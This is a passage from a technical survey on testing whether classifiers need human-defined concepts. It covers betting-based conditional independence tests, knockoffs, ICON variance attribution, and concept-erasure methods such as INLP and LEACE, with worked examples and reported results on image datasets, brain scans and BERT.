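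The usual statistical remedy is to hold the other concepts fixed. The analyst compares photographs in which the white coat is equally visible and checks whether the stethoscope still carries any information about the prediction.

### Three null hypotheses

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, turn this idea into formal tests. The null hypothesis of each test is that the concept makes no difference. For every concept j on a list, they compute a reading r_j, which measures how far the activation points along the concept's vector. The head's score for the target class is ŷ.

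The first null hypothesis is that the output is independent of the reading across a population of images:

P(ŷ | r_j) = P(ŷ).

The second is that the output is independent of the reading once all the other readings are known:

P(ŷ | r_j, other readings) = P(ŷ | other readings).

In their example, sticks often appear in pictures of dogs, so the output for "dog" depends on "stick" in the first sense. But once the readings for "tail" and "paws" are known, the reading for "stick" may add no information about the output, in which case the second null hypothesis is true.

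The third test concerns a single image. The analyst picks a set S of other concepts, then gathers one group of activations that match the image's readings on S and another that match its readings on both S and concept j. The analyst runs the head on both groups, and the null hypothesis is that the outputs have the same distribution. For a photograph of a zebra, with S = {body} and j = stripes, the test compares activations with a similar body reading to activations with similar readings for both body and stripes.

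None of the three tests changes only the concept in an image. Even the third, which runs the head on new activations, is meant to sample them as they naturally occur.

### Orthogonal is not independent

With a linear head, the slope of the class score along a concept vector v is w·v, where w is the vector of class weights, so TCAV treats v as irrelevant if it is orthogonal to w. Teneggi and Sulam prove that orthogonality is neither necessary nor sufficient for two vectors' readings to be independent.

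To show the first half, they spread activations of length one evenly over a sphere. The output is the first number in the activation, and the concept reading is the second. The two directions are orthogonal, but when the output is 0.99, the reading must lie between −0.14 and 0.14. The output and the reading are therefore dependent, even though changing the second number alone would never affect the output.

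The second half matters more for necessity. Their proof is general, but an example with four equally common activations can show the effect. Let v = (1, 0, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

| Activation | Concept reading | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.87) | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| (0.4, −0.3, 0.87) | 0.4 | 0 |
| (−0.4, 0.9, 0.17) | −0.4 | 0.48 |
| (−0.4, 0.3, 0.87) | −0.4 | 0 |

Whether the reading is high or low, the output is 0.48 half the time and 0 the other half, so the first null hypothesis is true. Suppose the network predicts the class when the output exceeds 0.4. Changing the first activation's reading from 0.4 to −0.4 turns it into the fourth activation, and the network no longer predicts the class. The prediction therefore needs the concept, but a test of the first null hypothesis can't detect this. Holding the second number fixed at 0.3 reveals the dependence. Conditioning on other concepts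 can therefore expose a real effect as well as remove a false one.

### Testing by betting

To test these hypotheses, Teneggi and Sulam use a method that measures evidence by the winnings from bets. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) explains that anyone who claims a probability distribution describes a phenomenon should be willing to sell bets at the prices the distribution implies. A sceptic who buys those bets and multiplies the stake many times over has strong evidence against the claim.

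Here the sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis in each round:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × payoff).

The sceptic chooses what fraction of current wealth to stake before seeing the next data. The payoff lies between −1 and 1, and its average must be zero if the null hypothesis is true. For a 5% error rate, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis as soon as wealth reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

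In a fair game, a sceptic's average wealth cannot rise above its starting value of 1. The probability that wealth ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%. If it were higher, a sceptic who stopped on reaching 20 would have an average wealth above 1. The 5% limit holds however often the analyst checks the running total.

A stake of one half and a payoff of 0.2 raise wealth by 10%. If this happened every round, wealth would be 19.2 after 31 rounds and 21.1 after 32, so the test would end at round 32. If wealth grew by 1% per round instead, the test would take 302 rounds. Real payoffs vary, and some are losses.

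The test gets fair payoffs for the first null hypothesis by taking two images and swapping their concept readings. If the output and the reading are independent, the swapped pairs of output and reading are statistically indistinguishable from the real ones. The test uses earlier rounds to build a function ρ that is high for combinations more typical of real pairs than of swapped ones. The payoff is the hyperbolic tangent of the difference between ρ on the real pairs and ρ on the swapped pairs, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Under the null hypothesis, a gain is as likely as a loss of the same size.

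The choice of ρ affects what the test can detect. Teneggi and Sulam build ρ from a kernel, a formula for how similar two data points are. In a simulation of the second null hypothesis, the test never rejected the hypothesis with a linear kernel, however strongly the output depended on the concept. It did reject the hypothesis with a Gaussian kernel, and sooner when the dependence was stronger.

Teneggi and Sulam use this speed to rank concepts, treating those with earlier rejections as more important. They acknowledge that they have no statistical guarantee for the rejection times. The ranking also measures how easily the test detects a dependence, not how many labels would change without the concept. A concept that shifts the output slightly but reliably on every image may rank above one that decides the label on a few images.

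### Resampling a concept given the others

For the second null hypothesis, the test has to replace an image's stripes reading with one drawn from images whose other concept readings are similar. Swapping readings between two arbitrary images would also break the link between stripes and the other concepts. The test then compares the real combination of output, stripes reading and other readings with the combination that contains the new stripes reading. The output is the same in both, because the test does not run the network again.

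This requires a sampler, a procedure that draws a plausible value of one concept given the others. The model-X assumption is that this conditional distribution is known. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes it as arguably milder than modelling the output, because relationships among inputs are often easier to model than their relationship with the output. The paper's test replaces a feature's information with such a draw and compares the model's loss before and after. It therefore measures how the model performs without that information, which Teneggi and Sulam's second test does not.

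Their sampler gives every image in a reference set a weight that falls as its other readings move away from those of the image being tested. It picks one image according to these weights, takes its stripes reading and adds a little noise. They set the weights so that the effective number of images,

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights),

is 2,000 in every experiment on real photographs. A larger number weakens the conditioning, and in the limit the sampler ignores the other concepts altogether.

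An effective number of 2,000 would be about a fifth of the 9,469 training images in one of the three datasets. Images that far apart can still differ in the concepts the test is supposed to hold fixed. Suppose the head uses only the body, and stripes are correlated with the body. If the sampler matches bodies loosely, the resampled stripes will fit the body less well than the real ones, and the test can reject even though stripes add nothing. The 5% error rate holds for a correct sampler but can be higher with an approximate one.

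### Many concepts at once

Testing 20 irrelevant concepts at the 5% level produces one false rejection on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 64%. Teneggi and Sulam therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. With 20 concepts and a 5% target, the first concept to be rejected must reach a wealth of 20/0.05 = 400, the second 200, the third 133, and so on. The procedure stops when no remaining concept reaches the next threshold. At a steady gain of 10% per round, reaching 400 takes 63 rounds, compared with 32 to reach the threshold of 20 for a single test. The guarantee holds under any dependence between the tests, which is useful here because correlated concepts give correlated results.

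Enkhbayar (2025) controls the same rate with knockoffs in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that preserves its correlations with the other features but carries no further information about the outcome. The analyst fits one model to the features and their knockoffs together, and keeps the features that get clearly larger coefficients than their copies. Enkhbayar applied this to a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activation as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input. The method selected 129 of the 512 most active features in one layer of a small language model, with the target rate set at 10%.

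The outcome in this experiment was the sentiment label of a film review rather than the language model's output. The 129 features carry information about sentiment, but the experiment does not test whether the model uses it. Replacing the label with the model's output would bring the method closer to testing necessity. The knockoffs would still need to change, because Enkhbayar draws them from a normal distribution. One of the selected features is active on only 5.2% of inputs and zero on the rest, and a normally distributed copy cannot mimic it because the copy is almost never exactly zero.

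### Counting red threes

Teneggi and Sulam checked their tests on a network that counts coloured digits, using images they generated so that they knew the true dependences. The number of blue zeros influenced the number of green fives. The numbers of green fives and orange threes together set the probability of an extra red three, which was 0.9 if the product of the two counts was at least 3 and 0.1 otherwise. The network counted digits with over 99% accuracy.

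Blue zeros and red threes are correlated only through the green fives. The conditional test kept its false rejections for blue zeros within the 5% limit. With only 100 images, however, it ranked the unrelated blue twos above the green fives. In single images, the third test identified green fives as important for the predicted number of red threes when orange threes were present. Without orange threes, the product is 0 however many green fives there are, and the test correctly detected no effect.

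For comparison, they applied a saliency method, which highlighted only the red threes. They consider this misleading because a user would not learn that the prediction depends on green fives. But the saliency map is probably closer to the truth about what the network needs. A network that relied only on the other digits would be right about 90% of the time. To exceed 99%, it must use the red threes themselves, and erasing a green five should rarely change its count.

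The tests detect a dependence because the list of concepts contains only the other digits. If the list also included the actual number of red threes, the green fives would explain almost nothing more. A conditional test can remove the influence only of concepts on its list. An auditor who tests the stethoscope without listing the white coat can therefore get a valid rejection, at the stated error rate, for a network that relies only on coats.

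### Results on three image datasets

The experiments on photographs used eight models that, like CLIP, compare images with text. For comparison, Teneggi and Sulam fitted a linear model that predicts the class from the concept readings and ranked concepts by its weights. They measured how well the rankings from different models agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The first dataset, Animals with Attributes 2, has 37,322 images of 50 species. For each of ten species, Teneggi and Sulam tested ten attributes the species has and ten it lacks, then counted a method's top ten as its "important" attributes. Against the annotations, the test of the first null hypothesis had an F1 score of 0.65, the conditional test 0.57 and the linear model 0.53. Picking ten of the twenty at random would give 0.50 on average, so the last two scores are not far above chance. In the conference version, *Testing Semantic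 Importance via Betting*, they explain that they used the top ten because most concepts had rejection rates above 5%. The first null hypothesis is evidently false for many attributes the species doesn't have.

The second dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, with attributes annotated for each image. They applied the single-image test to 14 attributes per image, seven present and seven absent. The F1 score was 0.93 when the set S contained one or two other concepts and 0.88 when it contained four. These scores are much higher, but the seven present attributes were chosen because they are more common in the bird's class than elsewhere. Images that share such an attribute belong to the class more often, so any accurate classifier will give them higher outputs, whichever features it uses.

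The small size of S further limits the single-image test. With 14 attributes, each concept has 8,192 possible sets, too many to test, so the test averages over random sets of a fixed size. When S contains only one concept, the other twelve can still vary with the one being tested, so most of the confounding that the conditional test was designed to remove can remain.

The third dataset, Imagenette, has 13,394 images in ten easily separated classes and no concept annotations. Agreement between models was 0.51 for the first test, 0.54 for the conditional test, 0.59 for the single-image test and 0.45 for the linear model. The single-image test also found "fishing" important for a photograph of an English springer in water, although the concept might not matter for the breed in general. Teneggi and Sulam suggest that the models may have a similar structure of dependence. But the tests used the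 same photographs for every model, and correlations in those photographs would produce some agreement even between models that rely on different features.

| Dataset | First test, agreement | Conditional test, agreement | Single-image test, agreement | Linear model, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 0.50 | 0.46 | – | 0.36 |
| Birds | – | – | 0.81 to 0.84 | – |
| Imagenette | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.45 |

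### Dividing a layer's variance

A significance test shows only whether a dependence exists. ICON, which Rane and colleagues developed for auditing shortcuts, measures how large it is. It splits the variance of a layer's activations into a share for each listed concept, a share for the outcome (the true label) and an unexplained remainder. These add up to 1, so the analyst can compare them across layers.

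The first step, partial least squares, finds two weighted sums, one of the concepts and the outcome and the other of the hidden units, that have the highest possible covariance. It subtracts what this pair accounts for and repeats the search on the remainder until a new pair contributes less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

The second step assigns each pair's variance to individual concepts. No calculation can determine how to divide the variance that correlated concepts share, so Rane and colleagues use a rule. They add the concepts to a regression one at a time, from the largest squared weight to the smallest. They credit the first concept with all the variance it can explain, and each later one with only the additional variance it explains.

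Suppose a single hidden unit registers the patient's sex exactly, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex. Different rules give different shares:

| Rule | Sex | Income | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each concept alone | 1 | 0.36 | – |
| Loss when the concept is left out | 0.64 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Average over both orders | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 |
| ICON, largest weight first | 1 | 0 | 0 |

ICON gives the right answer here. Now suppose the unit is an equally weighted sum of two standardised concepts with a correlation of 0.9. Whichever concept enters first explains 95% of the unit's variance and leaves 5% for the other, and sampling noise decides the order because the true weights are equal. Rane and colleagues choose the rule to reduce false positives, but it can assign almost none of the variance to a concept the network uses.

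ICON also assumes that the layer encodes concepts linearly. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's example, tigers and zebras are at opposite corners of a square. Neither coordinate correlates with stripes, so ICON would give stripes no share.

### A benchmark with known answers

Rane and colleagues generated small images from 16 visual attributes and trained 90 networks on them. They created 100 concepts, of which 15 influenced the image. The other 85 had a true importance of zero, and 60 of those were correlated with one of the 15. Each method received 500 images and 30 concepts. They measured each method's error as the total variation distance from the true importances, which runs from 0 for perfect recovery to 1 for complete disagreement.

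| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The methods differed most in how they treated concepts that merely accompany others. As the correlation between concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a linear probe gave to irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance that ICON gave them grew by a factor of at most 1.2. ICON also needed less data. Its error levelled off at about 250 images, whereas the closest competitor, which measures the loss when a concept is left out, needed about 5,000 to match it in the last hidden layer.

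The benchmark defines true importance as the share of a layer's variance that changes when one intervenes on the concept. A concept can have high true importance in a hidden layer without influencing the class. Thirteen of the concepts affected the image but not the outcome, and together they had 72% to 84% of the true importance in the second-to-last hidden layer but 1% to 2% at the output logit. A perfect score in a hidden layer can therefore reflect information that later layers discard. ICON had no advantage at the logit, which is the most relevant place to look for an effect on the class.

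### Lenses and timestamps in skin images

Rane and colleagues used skin-cancer images to test whether ICON's score follows a shortcut's real influence. They trained ten networks, varying the share of melanoma training images with a pasted-in microscope lens from 0% to 90%. They audited all ten on the same images, with the lens in 10% of the melanomas. At the output, the lens's share of the variance assigned to the listed concepts and classes rose from about 0% to 43% across the ten networks.

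To measure how much each network relied on the lens, they compared its accuracy on clean images with its accuracy on images with lenses inserted at the same rate as in its training data. For the nine networks trained with lenses, the difference grew from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points. ICON tracks this increase well. However, the 43% describes variance in the logits, and many logits can change without changing the label, so it does not mean that 43% of melanoma predictions would disappear without the lens.

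In a second experiment, they took a network trained on data in which 40% of the melanoma images showed the lens, and added a timestamp to a growing share of the lens images in the auditing dataset. None of the training images had a timestamp. As the correlation between lens and timestamp rose from 0.32 to 0.95, ICON's score for the timestamp stayed below 1%. The score from ordinary concept vectors varied between 0.5% and 11%, and the score from difference-of-means vectors stayed at about 9%.

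This supports ICON's claim to avoid false positives, but it doesn't test for false negatives. If the network had relied on both the lens and the timestamp, the rule for shared variance could still have given one of them nearly all the credit at a correlation of 0.95.

The same competition occurs between a concept and the outcome. If a shortcut almost always accompanies melanoma in the auditing dataset, and the melanoma label gets the larger weight, the label also gets the shortcut's share. An auditor should therefore use images in which the suspected shortcut and the diagnosis are only weakly correlated, as Rane and colleagues did in the first experiment.

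### Two audits of brain scans

The ground truth was unknown for the binge-drinking network. ICON attributed more of the output to sex than to any other concept, and drinking explained essentially nothing more once sex was accounted for. The linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it included drinking and several health-related concepts such as body mass index, which left the explanation ambiguous. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3% after retraining on sex-balanced data, which supports ICON's result. However, retraining shows what a new network can learn without the correlation, rather than how the original would respond to an edited scan.

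The second network estimated people's ages from brain scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to age and under 1% to a few other concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status and sex just behind age. Both correlate with age in this population, so a probe can predict them from an activation that encodes little besides age.

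Rane and colleagues took the top five concepts from each method, eight in all, and ran two checks. In the first, they sampled participants so that a concept no longer correlated with age, then looked for a rise in the network's error. They could do this for six concepts, and none produced a significant change in error. The largest average change was 0.069 years. They could not build the sample for employment status because the youngest age group contained no retired people.

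The second check was a conditional independence test. It used age and the other seven concepts to predict both the network's output and the concept being tested, then measured whether the two sets of prediction errors were correlated. Only the date of the scan, reaction time and frequency of alcohol use passed the significance threshold of 0.0063. These were also ICON's top three concepts after age, although the match depended on a small margin, since blood pressure had a p-value of 0.0065.

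A statistically significant dependence may matter little in practice, as with reaction time. The output depends on reaction time given the other seven concepts and age (p < 0.001), but it accounts for 0.1% of the variance. Breaking its correlation with age changed the average error by 0.010 years, well within the variation between training runs.

### What the unexplained share can reveal

The unexplained remainder provides a partial check on the concept list, which probes and concept vectors don't provide. In the skin-cancer networks, the remainder was about 80% or more in every hidden layer. At the output, it was about 55% for the network trained without lenses and 42% for the one trained with lenses in 40% of melanomas. Rane and colleagues point out that the remainder combines concepts missing from the list with concepts that the layer encodes nonlinearly, and that it doesn't identify what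 is missing.

A small remainder can also occur when the list is incomplete. Suppose a unit responds only to the white coat, the list contains only the stethoscope, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. The stethoscope then accounts for 0.9² = 81% of the unit's variance, leaving 19% unexplained. The check is weakest when the missing concept is closely correlated with a listed one, which is also when a false conclusion about the listed one is most likely.

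### Concepts that always coincide

Suppose every image in the auditing dataset has both stripes and a mane or neither, as in dataset 1, and that the readings record this exactly. Once we know about the mane, the stripes have only one possible value and can add no information:

P(ŷ | stripes, mane) = P(ŷ | mane).

The same is true if the two concepts are swapped, so both conditional null hypotheses hold, whatever the head computes. A network might predict "zebra" only when it detects both stripes and a mane. Removing either one would then make every zebra image lose its label, so each concept has a counterfactual necessity of 1. A correct conditional test will nevertheless reject neither null hypothesis, and more images of the same kind will not change this. ICON would attribute all the variance the concepts share to whichever came first.

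Concepts that nearly coincide cause a milder version of the problem. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.95, only 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the variance in one is left after accounting for the other, so a linear test needs roughly ten times as many images as it would for uncorrelated concepts. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) reports a simulation in which an important feature was highly correlated with an unimportant one. A test that first used a complex model to predict the outcome from all the other features lost power, because the model had already captured part of the important feature's signal. An auditor can test the two concepts as a single group, which avoids wrongly concluding that neither matters but doesn't show which one does. To separate them, the auditor needs images in which one occurs without the other.

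A rejection can also wrongly suggest that a concept is necessary. In the toy head with a zebra logit of 2s + 6b and a rival at 5, the logit depends on stripes given the body, and a good conditional test will detect this, but the body alone determines the label. Testing the label instead of the logit would avoid this error, but it would not help if the network used a mane that often accompanies the stripes and is not among the listed concepts. Dependence given the other concepts therefore neither follows from necessity nor proves it.

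## Erasing the concept from the hidden layer

An auditor can test whether a zebra prediction needs stripes by removing the stripe concept from the photograph's activation and running the head on the result. If the head no longer predicts "zebra", the prediction needed something that the edit removed. In this test the auditor changes the concept, whereas in counts and independence tests the auditor only observes it. The test therefore comes closer to measuring counterfactual necessity, the probability that the prediction would be lost if the concept were absent. Removing the concept is the hard part, and two reasonable ways of doing it can give opposite results for the same photograph.

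### One direction, two concepts

The simplest erasure deletes the part of the activation z that lies along the concept vector v, which has length one:

z′ = z − (z·v)v.

For example, a layer might have two units with an activation of (1, 1), followed by a head that predicts the class when 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ exceeds 1. The logit is 1.4, so the head predicts the class. If the concept vector is (1, 0), erasing the concept leaves (0, 1). The logit drops to 0.6 and the head no longer predicts the class, which suggests that the concept is necessary for the class.

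The same layer holds a second concept, with the vector (0.6, 0.8). The edit removed the first concept entirely, but it also reduced the second concept's reading by 43%, from 1.4 to 0.8. Either loss could explain why the prediction changed.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call an intervention complete if it fully removes or changes the target concept, and selective if it leaves other concepts alone. The readings suggest that the edit above is complete but not selective. An unselective edit can make a concept look necessary when the head was using something else that the edit also changed. If an edit is incomplete, a necessary concept can look unnecessary because the head can still use what remains of it.

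Suppose the auditor keeps the second reading at 1.4 while setting the first to 0. Only the activation (0, 1.75) does this. Its logit is 1.05, so the network still predicts the class. The auditor has completely erased the same concept in both cases but reached opposite conclusions. To choose between them, the auditor would need to know whether a real image without the first concept would keep the second at full strength, and can't determine that from the geometry of the layer.

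### Amnesic probing

One projection often leaves part of the concept behind. In the earlier example, the layer's first unit carries stripes plus noise and its second unit carries only the same noise, so the activation is (s + n, n). The best linear classifier for stripes has the direction (1, −1). Projecting that direction out leaves both units at n + s/2, so both respond to stripes.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) deals with this using iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects out the directions it uses, and repeats with a new classifier until one is at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. In the two-unit layer, the second classifier uses the direction (1, 1), and projecting that out leaves (0, 0). This removes the stripes but also removes n, which might be something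 the head needs, such as the picture's brightness.

They applied the method to the language model BERT, whose activations have 768 numbers, and measured how often it identified the right word in a sentence after the edit. Without the edit, it was right about 94% of the time. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

| Property erased | Directions erased | Probe accuracy before | Words right after erasure | Words right after random erasure |
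|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last two rows show the clearest result. A probe can read phrase boundaries from the layer, yet BERT predicts words just as well after they are erased. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure (0.085), although six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions, so whether BERT needs a property also depends on the task.

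For the 12 parts of speech, the 28-point gap between the last two columns is good evidence that BERT uses information the erasure removed. The evidence for grammatical role is much weaker, because the gap is five points and erasing any 738 of the 768 directions destroys almost everything.

As a second control, Elazar and colleagues restored the erased property by attaching a learned vector for the correct label to each erased activation and retraining the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical role, so erasing grammatical role must have removed other information too. Full recovery is only limited evidence that erasure removed nothing else, because the retrained layer may have learned to use the label in a way the original never did. Adding labels to unedited activations also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

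The random control matches the number of directions erased but not the size of the edit. Twelve random directions out of 768 hold on average 1.6% of an activation's variance, while the directions that separate nouns from verbs may hold far more. Part of any difference between their effects could therefore come from the larger edit.

### LEACE and the equal-means theorem

INLP removes so many directions because it searches for them one classifier at a time. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) finds the minimal edit directly. It starts from the theorem that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if the mean activation is the same for every value of the concept.

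One half of the proof relies on the fact that a linear classifier's average output over a group of activations equals its output at the group's mean. If striped and unstriped images have the same mean activation, the classifier gives both groups the same average output. For any convex measure of error, varying the output around that average cannot reduce the expected error, so always outputting the average does at least as well.

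To make the means equal, an edit only has to remove the covariance between activation and concept. Many linear edits do so. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. In its general form,

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − μ),

where μ is the mean activation, W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the rescaled directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For one yes-or-no concept and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, this simplifies to

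r(z) = z − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ,

where δ is the pattern CAV, the difference between the two means. The fraction estimates how much more of the concept this activation has than average, and the formula subtracts that amount along δ.

In the two-unit layer, δ is (1, 0) and Σ⁻¹δ is proportional to (1, −1). The fraction equals s − s̄, where s̄ is the average amount of stripes. The edit turns (s + n, n) into (s̄ + n, n), so the stripes no longer vary and the noise is unchanged. INLP left (0, 0) in the same example.

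LEACE sets the concept to its average rather than to "absent", so it tests a different counterfactual. In the toy head from the start, the zebra logit is 2s + 6b and a rival class has a logit of 7. A striped animal scores 8, but without its stripes it scores 6 and loses the label. If 60% of the images used to fit LEACE have stripes, the edit leaves s = 0.6 and a logit of 7.2, so the animal keeps the label. Stripes then look unnecessary only because they were common in the fitting data.

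The guarantee also depends on the data used to fit LEACE. The method equalises the means of those examples, but the means of new examples can still differ slightly.

### The same property, three erasures

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiment with three methods. The simplest, mean projection, takes the mean activation for each label, subtracts the mean activation for all the other labels, and projects out the resulting direction. It doesn't require a trained classifier. The unedited model was right on 94.1% of words.

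| Property | Method | Directions | Words right after erasure | Words right after random erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Grammatical role | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
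| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, probably because the layer has only 768 dimensions. Removing 779 random directions erases the whole layer, while INLP's directions can overlap and leave part of it intact. The control is therefore not a useful comparison for those two properties, and their INLP results are weak evidence either way.

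With mean projection and LEACE, the effect of erasure is clearly distinguishable from the control for all three properties, but much smaller than the original experiment suggested. Erasing the 12 parts of speech reduced performance by 32 points in the first study, 21 when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated it with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. The results still support the conclusion that BERT uses part of speech, but if the LEACE estimate is right, the original figure was eight times the actual effect.

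Even the smaller average combines very different results for different words. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell by 68 points from 88% under both newer methods, while accuracy on verbs did not change. The percentages for determiners are all multiples of 1/34, which suggests a very small sample, but differences this large suggest that necessity has to be tested separately for each target class.

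Accuracy after erasure is higher with the newer methods, but the probe results suggest this is not because they erase less. A probe for the 12 parts of speech scored 24% after mean projection and 26% after LEACE, both below the 32% from always guessing the most common part of speech. After INLP, it scored 34%.

### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues propose measuring both properties before drawing any conclusion about the model. They train separate validation probes, one for the target concept and one for a concept that should stay the same, on data in which the two concepts are independent. They then apply the probes to the edited activation.

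After a perfect erasure, the probe for the target should be maximally unsure and give each of the concept's k values a probability of 1/k. Completeness measures how close it comes:

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × distance from the uniform distribution,

where the distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the probe still gives "singular" 90% after an erasure of grammatical number, the distance is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the other probe's output, as a share of the largest change possible. If that probe goes from 90% to 60%, the change is 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, and selectivity is 0.67. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so an edit that does nothing, and is therefore perfectly selective, gets no credit.

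They had BERT choose between "locks" and "lock" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". The target concept is the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the bystander is the number of the noun nearer the verb, "keys". They tested methods that erase the concept and some that overwrite it with the opposite value. The scores below are for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

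| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Overwrites, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Fast gradient sign method | Overwrites, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation across their boundaries instead of onto them. Most settings of AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb from 98.6% to nearly zero, which is strong evidence that the choice depends on the grammatical number encoded in that layer. In layers 1 to 9, the nonlinear methods were the most reliable, so a concept vector that works well in the last layer may do poorly in earlier ones.

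Erasure's low completeness may mean that the concept is still there, or that the validation probe makes confident predictions on activations unlike any in its training data. Canby and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They did not test LEACE or mean projection, so the scores do not show whether these newer methods would do better.

Apart from its scores, overwriting has the advantage of testing necessity more directly. Counterfactual necessity concerns an image without stripes, and "no stripes" is one of the two values the concept can take. Overwriting sets the concept to that value, whereas the other kind of edit only leaves a probe unable to tell whether stripes are present.

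### When a copy survives

A network can store the same information more than once. Suppose units a and b both detect stripes, the zebra logit is 6 × max(a, b), and the highest competing logit is 5. A striped zebra has a = b = 1. If the concept vector is (1, 0), erasing it leaves b at 1 and the logit at 6, so the network still predicts zebra, even though it would not for the same animal without stripes. LEACE would handle this case because both units have a higher mean for striped images, so δ includes both.

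LEACE cannot erase a copy of the concept that doesn't change the mean activations of the groups with and without it. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's square of four animals, the striped and unstriped groups have the same mean, so LEACE leaves every activation unchanged. The test then shows no effect of stripes on any class. Yet moving a zebra from (−1, −1) to either unstriped corner lowers a zebra logit of −z₁ − z₂ from 2 to 0.

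Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, so few of those predictions can have needed gender. The gap in accuracy between women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the erased activations, the gap rose again to 0.158, which shows that some information about gender survived, although no linear probe should have been able to read it. An auditor should therefore keep the original classifier, because a refitted one can find a substitute for the missing concept and make the concept look unnecessary, even if the original network never used that substitute.

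In a language model, erased information can also return from the activations for other words, because later layers combine activations across words. Belrose and colleagues found that erasing part of speech from a single layer of BERT had little effect before layer 8 and did the most damage in layer 11. One explanation is that after an early erasure, the remaining layers recover the part of speech from the neighbouring words.

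To prevent this, Belrose and colleagues erase the concept from every layer in turn, fitting each LEACE edit to activations that already reflect the earlier edits. They tested the procedure on two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia, and measured prediction error in bits per byte of text. For LLaMA 7B, erasing part of speech raised the error from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between the units raised it to 3.24. They conclude that using only the older method would have led them to overstate how much the model depends on part of speech.

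### Minimal sets of concepts

Testing one concept at a time also misses redundancy between concepts, such as stripes and mane in the stripes-or-mane network. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, by Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, extends the test to sets of concepts.

A contrastive set is a minimal set of concepts such that erasing them all, while keeping the rest, changes the prediction. An abductive set is a minimal set of concepts such that keeping them all preserves the prediction, even if any or all of the others are erased. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it has the same effect. One image can have many sets of each kind.

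Suppose a head predicts "zebra" when it detects a horse-like body together with stripes or a mane, and a photograph shows all three. Erasing the body changes the prediction, and so does erasing the stripes and mane together. The contrastive sets are therefore {body} and {stripes, mane}. The abductive sets are {body, stripes} and {body, mane}.

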